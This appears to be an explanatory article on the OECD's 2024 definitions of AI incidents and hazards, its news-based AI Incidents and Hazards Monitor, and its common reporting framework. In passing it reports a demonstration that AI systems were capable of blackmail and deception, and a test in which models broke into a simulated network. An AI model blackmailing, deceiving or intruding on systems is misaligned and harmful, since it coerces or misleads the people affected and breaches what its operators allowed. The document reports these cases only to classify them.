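# The OECD's 2024 Definitions of AI Incidents, Serious Incidents and Hazards

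## Why the OECD set out to define an AI incident

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which an artificial intelligence system has led to harm, such as an injury, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a breach of someone's rights. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda (2024) set out both terms, and more serious grades of each, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a short paper that the OECD published on 6 May 2024. Until then, regulations and databases had differed on whether an event must cause actual harm to count as an incident, and on whether a near miss qualifies. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) credits the OECD with documenting that disagreement.

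### The OECD and the standing of its papers

The OECD dates from 1961. It has 38 member countries, according to *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024), and they use it to co-operate on economic, social and environmental questions. Two of the OECD's five categories of legal instrument matter here. Decisions of its Council are legally binding on every member that did not abstain. Recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and the countries that adhere to them are expected to do their best to implement them.

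The incident paper came out in a research series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, which the OECD describes as a collection of policy papers and working papers. It belongs to none of the five categories, and therefore obliges no company to report anything and no government to adopt its terms. It can supply wording to people who write rules or build databases. Even the Digital Safety Research Institute, two of whose researchers served as experts, announced the paper as a "recommendation", a term that carries more weight in OECD usage.

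Ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 3 May 2024, three days before the incident paper came out. Every definition in the paper depends on the term "AI system", which the Recommendation officially defines as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be capable of influencing a physical or virtual environment. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

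*What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says that member countries began working on a definition in 2018 and chose to define an "AI system" because it is more tangible than "AI" and easier to act on in policy. The post acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other software. It counts as AI both systems whose knowledge humans wrote in by hand, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and language models that learn from data. The OECD's terms can therefore still cover a harm when the technology behind it is old or simple.

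### Why counts and reports need common terms

Counts of AI incidents vary widely by source. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) reached 435 in January 2026 alone. Much of that gap exists because AIM automatically gathers and sorts news reports in many languages, while AIID relies on human editors to review each submission, which is slower, and its coverage leans towards English-language media.

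Definitions account for some of the rest, though nobody has measured how much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM, and cautions that the two define incidents slightly differently. AIM also held 5,312 hazards. Counting these as incidents would raise AIM's total by more than half, even though no additional harm had occurred.

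It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, that could be one incident or a thousand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the question as unresolved, both for harm spread over many people and for harm spread over many deployments of one model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pooled records from AIID, AIM and a third database, used the OECD's definition of an incident but followed AIID on the unit of counting. It treated one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. In doubtful cases the researchers kept records separate, because a missed merger leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merger removes an incident from the count. Their total of 1,901 incidents depends on that rule as well as on the definition.

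Definitions also matter for regulation, because a definition in a law decides who must file a report. A company operating in several countries may therefore face several tests for the same event. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argue that countries should align their reporting before they set up their schemes, since aligning later would be "costly and inefficient". They give no figures, but the argument is plausible because a regulator that has built forms and guidance around one meaning of "incident" has reasons to keep it. The OECD also wants operators and policymakers to learn from failures elsewhere in the world, and its *AI Incidents* page describes consistent reporting as a way to do so.

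In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls having a spreadsheet of cases in 2018 and no name for them. Sean McGregor heads the organisation behind AIID and later advised on the OECD paper. He settled on "incident" by eliminating the alternatives. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not name events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific. Other safety fields had already been using "incident" for decades, but in inconsistent ways.

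### Harm, risk, hazard and incident in older fields

Before settling its own terms, the OECD compared definitions from aviation, nuclear safety, medical devices, cybersecurity and other fields. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), published on 27 October, covers more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments.

Nearly every definition the OECD found starts from harm, but the definitions differ on what counts as harm. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, it means physical injury or damage to people's health, so a wrecked car with nobody in or near it involves no harm. IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic systems, adds damage to property and the environment. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, uses the term "damage" and includes discrimination, financial loss and loss of control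 over personal data. A hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity would do no harm as ISO 26262 defines it, but discrimination is a form of damage under the GDPR. The choice of definition matters a good deal for AI because many of its reported harms are not physical.

Risk combines the probability that an event will occur with the severity of its consequences. Perset and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby, because the consequences would be more severe even though the explosion is no more likely. ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect may be good.

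A hazard is a potential source of harm and need not be an event. Poor training data can be a hazard, and so can an arrangement that lets a system make inferences without human review. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In the stocktaking's example, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at an intersection and hits nobody, that is a near miss, and if someone is hurt, it is an incident.

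The older fields differ most in how they use the word "incident". In civil aviation, an incident is an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". A *serious* incident is one with a high probability of an accident, so it is close to a near miss. On the international scale for nuclear events, incidents are less severe than accidents, with levels up to 3 classed as incidents and levels from 4 upwards as accidents. The International Electrotechnical Commission uses "incident" as the general term for events that can also be called accidents if they cause harm, or near misses if they don't.

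None of these three reserves "incident" for events that did harm, but the OECD's 2024 paper does. Perset and Aranda explain that actual harm "is often associated with the concept of an incident", citing the stocktaking, which gives that claim only modest support. Of the nine definitions of "incident" it compares, only the one from a US cybersecurity framework plainly requires an actual effect. Separating actual harm from potential harm makes statistics clearer, because readers know that harm occurred in every incident counted. The drawback is that aviation and medical-device regulators have to abandon a familiar usage.

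### From the first workshops to publication

An OECD expert group on classification and risk began looking at AI incidents in 2020. Work on a definition began in 2022. The OECD consulted companies in Singapore in March, then presented a trial definition to two informal workshops on 19 July and 11 August. The participants included people from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), standards bodies, think tanks and AIID.

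Perset and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted that any short definition of harm could win broad agreement and preferred a process for judging cases one by one. Several wanted to include human rights violations, while others warned that tangible harm is hard to demonstrate in such cases. Participants also feared that mandatory reporting would make companies less willing to report near misses voluntarily. A few concerns were about what counts as AI. For example, "smart contracts", programs that carry out cryptocurrency trades automatically, may not use recognised AI techniques but can do similar damage.

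In November 2022 the OECD's secretariat presented a working definition of an AI incident to the Working Party on AI Governance, where national delegations discuss AI policy. It was much shorter than the final definition and covered events where the development or use of an AI system had caused harm to people, property or the environment, or had infringed human rights. A subsequent version had the word "allegedly" in square brackets, which would have included cases where nobody had yet established the harm, but the final text dropped the word.

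The OECD formalised an Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023. Its four co-chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Mark Latonero of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. EU and US officials therefore helped shape the definitions while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The experts at first ranked events in four tiers (hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident), but they reclassified near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close enough to harm.

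National delegations discussed drafts in 2023 and in February 2024. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved and declassified the paper on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the text of the AI Act. Perset and Aranda reprint the Act's definition of a "serious incident" in an annex and state that their definition of a serious AI incident aligns with it.

The Act's definition also changed during the drafting. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, which the stocktaking quotes, covered events that "might have led or might lead" to death or serious damage. The text that Parliament adopted covers only events that do lead to such harm. The OECD's paper and the Act therefore both require actual harm, a requirement on which the older fields disagree. It is hard to tell from the published record whether either influenced the other.

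### Common terms, with the scope left to each country

Perset and Aranda describe a compromise. Shared definitions are meant to make reporting systems interoperable, so that a record from one country makes sense in another, but each jurisdiction is free to choose which incidents and hazards to address. A government could adopt the vocabulary but collect reports only on deaths and injuries, or only on hazards in hospitals.

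Each jurisdiction may also decide for itself what "serious" means. The stocktaking had already identified problems with fixing this centrally, since verbal descriptions of severity tend to be vague and subjective, numerical thresholds are arbitrary, and a sum in US dollars means different things in different countries. The paper leaves the matter "for further discussion". The 38 countries seem unlikely to agree to much more, but the drawback is considerable, because two governments can both follow the OECD's definitions faithfully and still publish totals that shouldn't be compared.

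The body of the paper is also more tentative than its executive summary, which simply gives the definitions. In the chapters, each definition is labelled a "draft definition" in the heading and a "working definition" in the text underneath. Perset, Aranda and Rispal reprinted the definition of an AI incident in 2025 with the same wording but without the word "draft".

Outside the OECD, the terms have not become standard. In client slides from February 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said that there were no widely accepted definitions of an AI incident and that no authoritative governmental body had issued one. This is overstated, since the AI Act defines a serious incident in binding law, but it suggests that the OECD's paper carries little weight with practising lawyers. The OECD has since asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its reporting framework into a formal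 standard. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents the working draft, which defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", with an accompanying note that brings near misses back into the definition.

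## What counts as an incident, a serious incident, a disaster or a hazard

A case must meet four conditions to count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition. It must be "an event, circumstance or series of events", and it must involve the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems. That development, use or malfunction must "directly or indirectly" lead to harm, and the harm must be of a kind the definition lists. Perset and Aranda add notes to each definition, and many of the notes widen it considerably.

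### The clauses of the incident definition

The OECD's definition covers an "event", such as a crash, but also a "circumstance", which may have no obvious moment of occurrence, and a "series of events", which can include harm that builds up. Both of these additional terms are needed to cover the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, and many children went into foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, but the OECD's wording covers the scandal without those dates.

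An AI system does not have to malfunction for an event to count as an incident. "Use" includes deliberate and accidental misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose, so an image generator that works correctly can be part of an incident if a fraudster uses it. "Development" covers harm done before release. The notes also include interactions between AI systems, including agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. For example, two trading agents could each work as intended and still cause a loss together. "Indirectly" covers cases where human decisions come between the system and the harm, and Perset and Aranda set no minimum for how much the AI must contribute.

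The listed harms fall into four groups:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, and breaches of laws meant to protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The notes cover several harms that the list does not name. Damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation count as harms to rights, while financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property. Election interference counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that class elections as infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Two governments could therefore classify the same election disinformation campaign differently.

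The definition has no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, it would count an hour of sales lost to a shop's chatbot outage as an AI incident, because the shop has suffered a financial loss. However, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell the database's editors to exclude "ordinary friction", such as routine downtime, unless it has consequences that matter.

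AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated". The word "alleged" lets AIID record a claim without deciding whether it is true. The OECD's final wording has no "allegedly" and so requires actual harm, but Perset and Aranda don't state who must establish that the harm happened. Anyone who counts incidents from news reports and lawsuits will still be counting allegations.

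### Severity, and harm that has not happened

A serious AI incident is defined in the same way as an incident, but the harm must be graver: a death, serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Disruption to infrastructure also counts, but only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system blacks out a region for a week and engineers then restore the power, the disruption was reversible, so the blackout would be a serious incident only if it also caused another of the listed harms, such as the death of a hospital patient.

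Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, which some other scales cannot account for. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it leaves out diffuse harms such as job losses across an economy. The OECD's phrase "series of events" could include them, although the notes give no method for adding small harms together.

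An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted this from definitions by the UN's disaster risk office and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. The effects can be local and immediate, or widespread and lasting. Because the definition depends on a community's resources, the same water system failure might be a disaster in a small town but not in a capital city.

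For an AI hazard, it is enough that an incident could plausibly follow. If a serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow, the term is "serious AI hazard". The five terms fit on two axes:

| Severity of the harm | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed harm | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Grave harm | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Grave harm that disrupts a community or society | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard (no separate term) |

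Each row is a subset of the row above it, except that potential disasters have no separate term and are also called serious hazards. The OECD grades hazards by how bad the harm would be, regardless of how likely it is. A remote but plausible chance of many deaths is therefore a serious hazard, while a near-certainty of minor bruises is an ordinary one.

An event can fall into both columns. If a driverless car bruises a pedestrian, that is an incident but not a serious one. The same event could plausibly have killed the pedestrian, so it also seems to be a serious hazard. The paper does not address whether a database should record it as an incident, a serious hazard or both.

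### Four cases

**Training on protected works.** If a developer breaks the law by training a model on novels without permission, the training is an incident, because Perset and Aranda use copyright infringement during training as their example of harm that comes before deployment. The case is harder to classify when the law is unsettled. The same training run could be an incident in one country and lawful in another, and a pending lawsuit does not make it a hazard, because the copying has already happened and only its legality is in doubt. AIID's editors would leave the case out by default. Atherton and McGregor exclude stories in which AI is only the destination for training data, since the AI must help to cause the harm.

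The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a 2025 post about incident reporting, describes a woman who believed she had met the actor Brad Pitt online. Fraudsters sent her deepfake videos and AI-generated images, and she gave them 830,000 euros. The scam is clearly an incident. Her loss counts as harm to property, any psychological harm counts as harm to health, and the word "indirectly" in the definition covers the fraudsters' deliberate misuse of AI. It is less clear whether the scam is a *serious* incident. Losing 830,000 euros would ruin most people but hardly matter to a large bank, and the definition doesn't set a minimum loss or relate the loss to the victim's means.

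On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the events on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

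By that account, the Burlingame closure was a near miss, and therefore a hazard. It was probably a serious hazard, since a car driving among construction workers could plausibly kill someone. Breaking traffic rules would not make it an incident, because the only legal breaches on the list are of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights.

Psychological harm complicates this answer. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports a similar ride in May, when a car drove through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it. The passenger said he and his fiancé feared for their lives, and he later spoke of "a bit of PTSD". If that counts as harm to his health, the ride was an incident even though the car didn't crash. The notes include psychological harm but don't specify whether a few minutes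 of terror are enough or the effect has to last. Waymo's statement about November doesn't settle this either, because it covers only injuries and collisions.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) opens with a list of high-profile cases of harm that includes a demonstration that AI systems were capable of blackmail and deception. If researchers run such a test on invented people, nobody is harmed, so it is not an incident under the OECD's definition. It could be a hazard, because Perset and Aranda accept that hazards may arise at any stage of a system's life. Whether it is one depends largely on whether it could "plausibly" lead to an incident. A model that its developer is about to release is a stronger candidate than one that the developer will delete, but the notes don't mention release plans or safeguards. AIID's editors normally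 exclude results confined to testing from the incident collection, though they may file a demonstrated weakness as an "issue", their term for harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

### Whether near misses belong with hazards

Wei and Heim report that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, more than a year after the OECD's paper. Their own working definition, which they don't claim is ideal, covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but did not. AIID's definition also counts such near misses as incidents.

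Their main reason is that near misses are common and people can learn from them. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The OECD's scheme also puts very different things in the same class, such as a car that narrowly missed a worker and a flaw in training data that may never affect anyone.

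People can still report and study near misses under another name. The hospital figures are a good reason to collect near misses but not to call them incidents, and leaving them out keeps the incident count clearer.

AIID has a test for whether an event came close enough to harm to count as near harm, which the OECD's experts had not found. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously counts if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The car on Interstate 280 is a good candidate because an officer forced it to slow down. The Burlingame closure is harder to judge without knowing why nobody was hurt. The test is workable when the facts are available, and the OECD could have used something like it to mark near misses as a separate group within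 hazards. That would have kept near misses out of the incident count and made them easier to find.

### Whether a hazard is an event or a standing source of harm

The definition of a hazard begins with "an event, circumstance or series of events", but the notes also include AI-related risks and elements of a system's design, training and operating context. They describe hazards as "not simply AI models in general", which implies that a model can itself be a hazard. In this respect, the notes are closer than the definition to how older safety fields use the term.

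AIID faced the same problem in its first two years. It received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but none documented a misidentification. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category of "issue" so that the database would not exclude such reports. They took the idea from cybersecurity, which distinguishes a weakness in software from an event that exposes someone's data. Wei and Heim separate three things that the OECD calls hazards. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system and "situation" for a hazard exposed to the outside world, and they treat near misses as a separate category.

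The OECD's word "circumstance" is broad enough to cover a standing flaw, which is useful because a regulator would prefer to learn of the flaw before it does damage. But this breadth makes hazards hard to count. After the construction-zone events in May, Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars, and ABC7 reports seven cases on Bay Area roads in a single day. One could record the faulty software as one hazard, the seven cases as seven, or all of them as eight. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not need to choose, because its spokesman, in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, describes the company's driverless freeway operations as a whole as an "imminent hazard" and cites the repeated events as grounds.

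In 2024, Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to align AIID's "issues" with it. AIID's October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

### How weak the causal link may be

In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. It was included because the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Another entry was about a Californian police officer who had reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners. In both cases a person did the harm, using AI as a tool.

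Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is very hard to answer for the knife attack. According to the indictment, the attacker also bought beef to practise on, and someone that determined might have made his plans without a chatbot. The OECD has no equivalent test, so "indirectly" could cover any system that played some part. In a 2025 post, the OECD paraphrases "leads to" as "causes", which seems stricter, but it offers no test there either.

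"Plausibly" is just as loose. The definition sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Almost any capable system could plausibly contribute to an injury somewhere, so on that reading the term "hazard" would exclude very little.

Paeth and colleagues give the best defence of loose wording. Even the developer may be unable to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI, but aviation and cybersecurity collect reports despite similar uncertainty. A database can include doubtful cases and record how doubtful they are. For example, one classification scheme used with AIID marks facts about the causes of a failure as "known" or "potential".

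This answer works well for a database but less well for a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim recount how US car manufacturers exploited unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over. During investigations, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later issued a recall for the problems the regulator had identified. A government that copied "indirectly" and "plausibly" into law without a further test would invite the same arguments.

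### Whether breaking the law is itself a harm

Suppose local labour law requires employers to consult staff before introducing AI scheduling software, and an employer introduces it without doing so, but no worker is worse off as a result. This is still an AI incident, because the definition counts a breach of a law that protects labour rights as a harm. That fits poorly with a scheme built on the difference between actual and potential harm. It also means that whether an incident has occurred depends on the country's laws, as with training on protected works.

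The same question arises about human rights in the checkpoint reports. McGregor and colleagues considered whether the mere existence of the facial recognition system affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The OECD's wording allows that reading, because a "circumstance" can lead to a violation of human rights without any misidentification. McGregor and colleagues also saw a difficulty with causation, since the people running the checkpoints might impose the same harms without the system.

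The case for counting a breach of law as harm is strong where the law protects people from being wronged. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects because of her ethnicity has been wronged even if she would not have got the job anyway. Paeth and colleagues found it inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm like this had definitely occurred or only might have. A court or regulator can establish that someone broke a law, so a breach can serve as a sign of harm that is hard to observe directly.

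The reply is much less convincing for procedural breaches like the employer's. Consultation rules exist to make harm less likely, so a failure to consult looks more like a hazard than an incident. However, the definition does not distinguish procedural rules from other laws.

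## How the OECD's monitor and reporting framework apply the terms

The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses language models to apply the 2024 definitions to the news every day. The OECD calls it a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it asks readers not to treat what AIM displays as its official view. An "incident" in AIM is therefore a language model's classification of press coverage, and a person applying the definition carefully might disagree with it.

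### From news article to entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method used since November 2024, which replaced older machine-learning techniques. The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes only events that the service has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. It could therefore miss a harm if press coverage doesn't mention that software was involved.

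Two OpenAI models then classify each event from a summary. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

The same two models then classify each article from its content, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, if the models labelled an event an incident from its summary but label two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If they label none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

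This makes the labels more reliable in one way, since an article contains more detail than a summary. But the majority can be wrong about the facts. If two early articles report that a driverless car hit nobody and a third, better informed, mentions an injury, the event is still labelled a hazard. The OECD gives no rule for ties.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary for each entry and adds details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It draws on three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country so that outlets from large countries don't dominate. Finally, to find duplicates, AIM converts the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar lists, and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with the new one. If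 none does, AIM creates a new entry.

AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, which is a problem for harms that take time to emerge. A victim may die weeks after an accident, or a passenger may report psychological harm long after a frightening ride. Lawsuits and recalls also tend to come late. AIM may count such follow-ups again, whereas *Whose Risks Count?* grouped them with the original incident.

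The OECD described the same steps and the same three models in September 2025, and the text had not changed by 2 December 2026. OpenAI released all three models between May 2024 and January 2025, so they are old by current standards. AIM's practice seems to have changed in at least one respect since the OECD wrote the methodology, because the explanations beside its labels refer to two categories that the methodology doesn't include, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use".

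### Ten entries a day or thirty

The methodology gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards AIM identifies each day. The first is around 10, from about 1,000 AI events. A later note gives an average of 30, without explaining the difference.

Recent data fit the higher figure better. The total on the front page of the OECD's *AIM* rose from about 19,533 on 2 December 2026 to about 19,660 four days later, or roughly 32 a day. Stanford HAI's figure of 435 incidents for January 2026 comes to 14 a day even without hazards. The lower figure may date from a time when AIM found fewer incidents and hazards. The choice of figure affects estimates of how selective AIM is, since the lower one implies that 1% of AI events get through and the higher one implies 3%.

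### Where the labels depart from the definitions

AIM uses only two of the OECD's five terms as labels. On 1 December it listed fake photographs of two South Korean actors on a date, and a lawsuit alleging that the chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children. It labelled both "incidents", with no label showing which was more serious.

Some of the labels in the OECD's *AIM* are hard to defend. A 5 December entry on its front page describes a fraudster who used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money. Bank staff and police intervened, and he lost nothing. AIM labels the event an incident, although its explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted". Under the 2024 definitions, an averted loss is a near miss and therefore a hazard. The man may have suffered distress, which could count as harm to his health, but AIM's explanation isn't based on that.

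Another entry combined a UK test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated corporate network, with a separate AI-assisted attack that disrupted real government services in Canada. The Canadian attack was an incident under any interpretation of the definition, but AIM's explanation focuses on the test, which it describes as "realized harm" even though the network was simulated. AIM also listed the Canadian attack in its own entry on the same day.

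On 6 December, 12 of the monitor's 20 newest entries were hazards, and several of these were warnings or announcements. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, had warned of human extinction, Bill Gates had urged the US Congress to regulate AI, and Tesla had set a target date for worldwide autonomous driving. The word "circumstance" in the definition may be broad enough to cover the dangers they were talking about. But if each new statement about a danger is counted as a new hazard, the count partly measures how often prominent people speak about dangers.

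Six of the 12 hazards concerned the possibility that AI will break widely used encryption. The entries included one about a fund to prepare for the threat, one about a change of encryption standard by Google and Mozilla, and two about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. All six could reasonably count as a single hazard. The methodology gives no error rate for the sorting, so these cases show that AIM makes mistakes but not how often.

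### What a count of press reports can show

AIM is most useful for tracking what the press covers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that the share of coverage has grown for some themes, declined for others, and risen and fallen for a third group. A policymaker could use this to see which harms are attracting attention, but a decline in coverage does not show that a theme has become safer, because journalists also lose interest in harms that have become routine.

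The number of reported incidents has risen sharply, but so has the amount of news about AI. According to AIM's front page, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In January 2026, AIM's builders reported at AAAI, an AI research conference, that the number of incidents was increasing but their rate, relative to all the AI-related events AIM detects, remained stable. The two statements may cover different periods, but both indicate that incidents have risen no faster than AI news.

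A fall in the share is only partly reassuring, because more articles about stock prices and new products would also lower it. If incidents doubled while AI news tripled, the share would fall by a third, even though twice as many people might have been hurt. Measuring risk would require dividing harms by some measure of use, such as miles driven or patients treated, and AIM has no such figures.

AIM also cannot show how many incidents occur. The OECD thinks that those covered in the media and academic publications are probably "only a small subset". A crash is easy to report, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Comparing data from before and after November 2024 is also risky because the method changed that month. The OECD is reclassifying older entries for consistency, and as of December 2026 it had not announced that the work was complete.

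Stanford HAI still uses AIID as its main source because AIID's records are more reliable and stable. Both databases show a steep increase, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both depend heavily on journalism, and their counts would rise together if reporters became more interested in AI.

### Harms to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether AIM and AIID could tell policymakers how AI affects people at work. On 1 August 2024, Ledford searched AIM for US entries since January 2023 that listed workers among those affected, and found 600, based on 6,744 news reports. AIM marked 35% of these entries as future threats, compared with 25% of the whole database. Future threats to arts, entertainment and recreation listed workers especially often, in 70% of cases.

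AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents, and Ledford judged 57 of them to be about labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. A policymaker using the database would have had to choose between narrow terms that missed most relevant incidents and broad terms that returned many irrelevant ones.

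Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. AIM used one label, "workers", for both people whose jobs AI might replace and the engineers who build it. Heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes could also make entertainment look more exposed than industries that journalists rarely cover.

The figures of 600 and 57 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from AIM's models and the second from Ledford's own judgement, which excluded speculative harms. The study also predates AIM's change of method, so some of its criticisms may no longer apply, though the one about entertainment may still hold. Of the 40 entries on AIM's front page on 2 and 6 December 2026, five listed workers among those affected, and three of these were about a fashion designer, a pair of actors and the leak of a song, but the sample is too small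 to prove much.

### The common reporting framework

People closer to an event could supply details that the press leaves out. The common reporting framework, which Perset and colleagues published in early 2025, specifies what to ask them. It covers hazards as well as incidents and is meant for voluntary and mandatory reporting.

The OECD started with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: its framework for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, AIM, and AIID. Ten criteria qualified because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. The OECD added another 19 because it considered them essential to describing an incident, so about two-thirds of the final list rests on its judgement. The rule for the first ten is also not entirely neutral, since three of the four sources belong to the OECD.

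The criteria fall into eight groups, which the OECD calls dimensions. Only seven criteria are mandatory.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |

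The largest cuts were to technical questions. Of 25 candidate questions about data and models, four remain, all optional. This makes the form easier for an ordinary user or a victim, who would not know how a developer trained the system, but the reports may include little information about why a system failed.

The mandatory items are a title, a description, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional, so a complete report could omit all three, making it difficult to recognise two reports of the same event. A government using the framework may make more items mandatory.

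For severity, the form offers all five of the 2024 terms, and the person filling it in may select more than one. A report on the driverless car that bruised a pedestrian could therefore record both an incident and a serious hazard, although the definitions don't make clear whether one event can be both. The form still has no separate option for a near miss.

The form also addresses the loose word "indirectly" by including a question about the causal link. Respondents can answer that the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also choose human error, a failure to act, a breach of legal requirements, or a combined category for overreliance and intentional misuse, or give an answer that is not on the list. Again, they may choose several answers, and they must explain their choice. The answers would let a researcher separate the cases where AI was the direct cause from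 those where it only contributed.

The options don't form a clean classification, because "direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how strong the link is, whereas most of the others describe what went wrong. Grouping overreliance with intentional misuse is particularly odd. A doctor who trusts a faulty diagnosis and a criminal who clones someone's voice need very different responses, but a reader could tell the two cases apart only from the written explanation.

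### Open submissions and adoption

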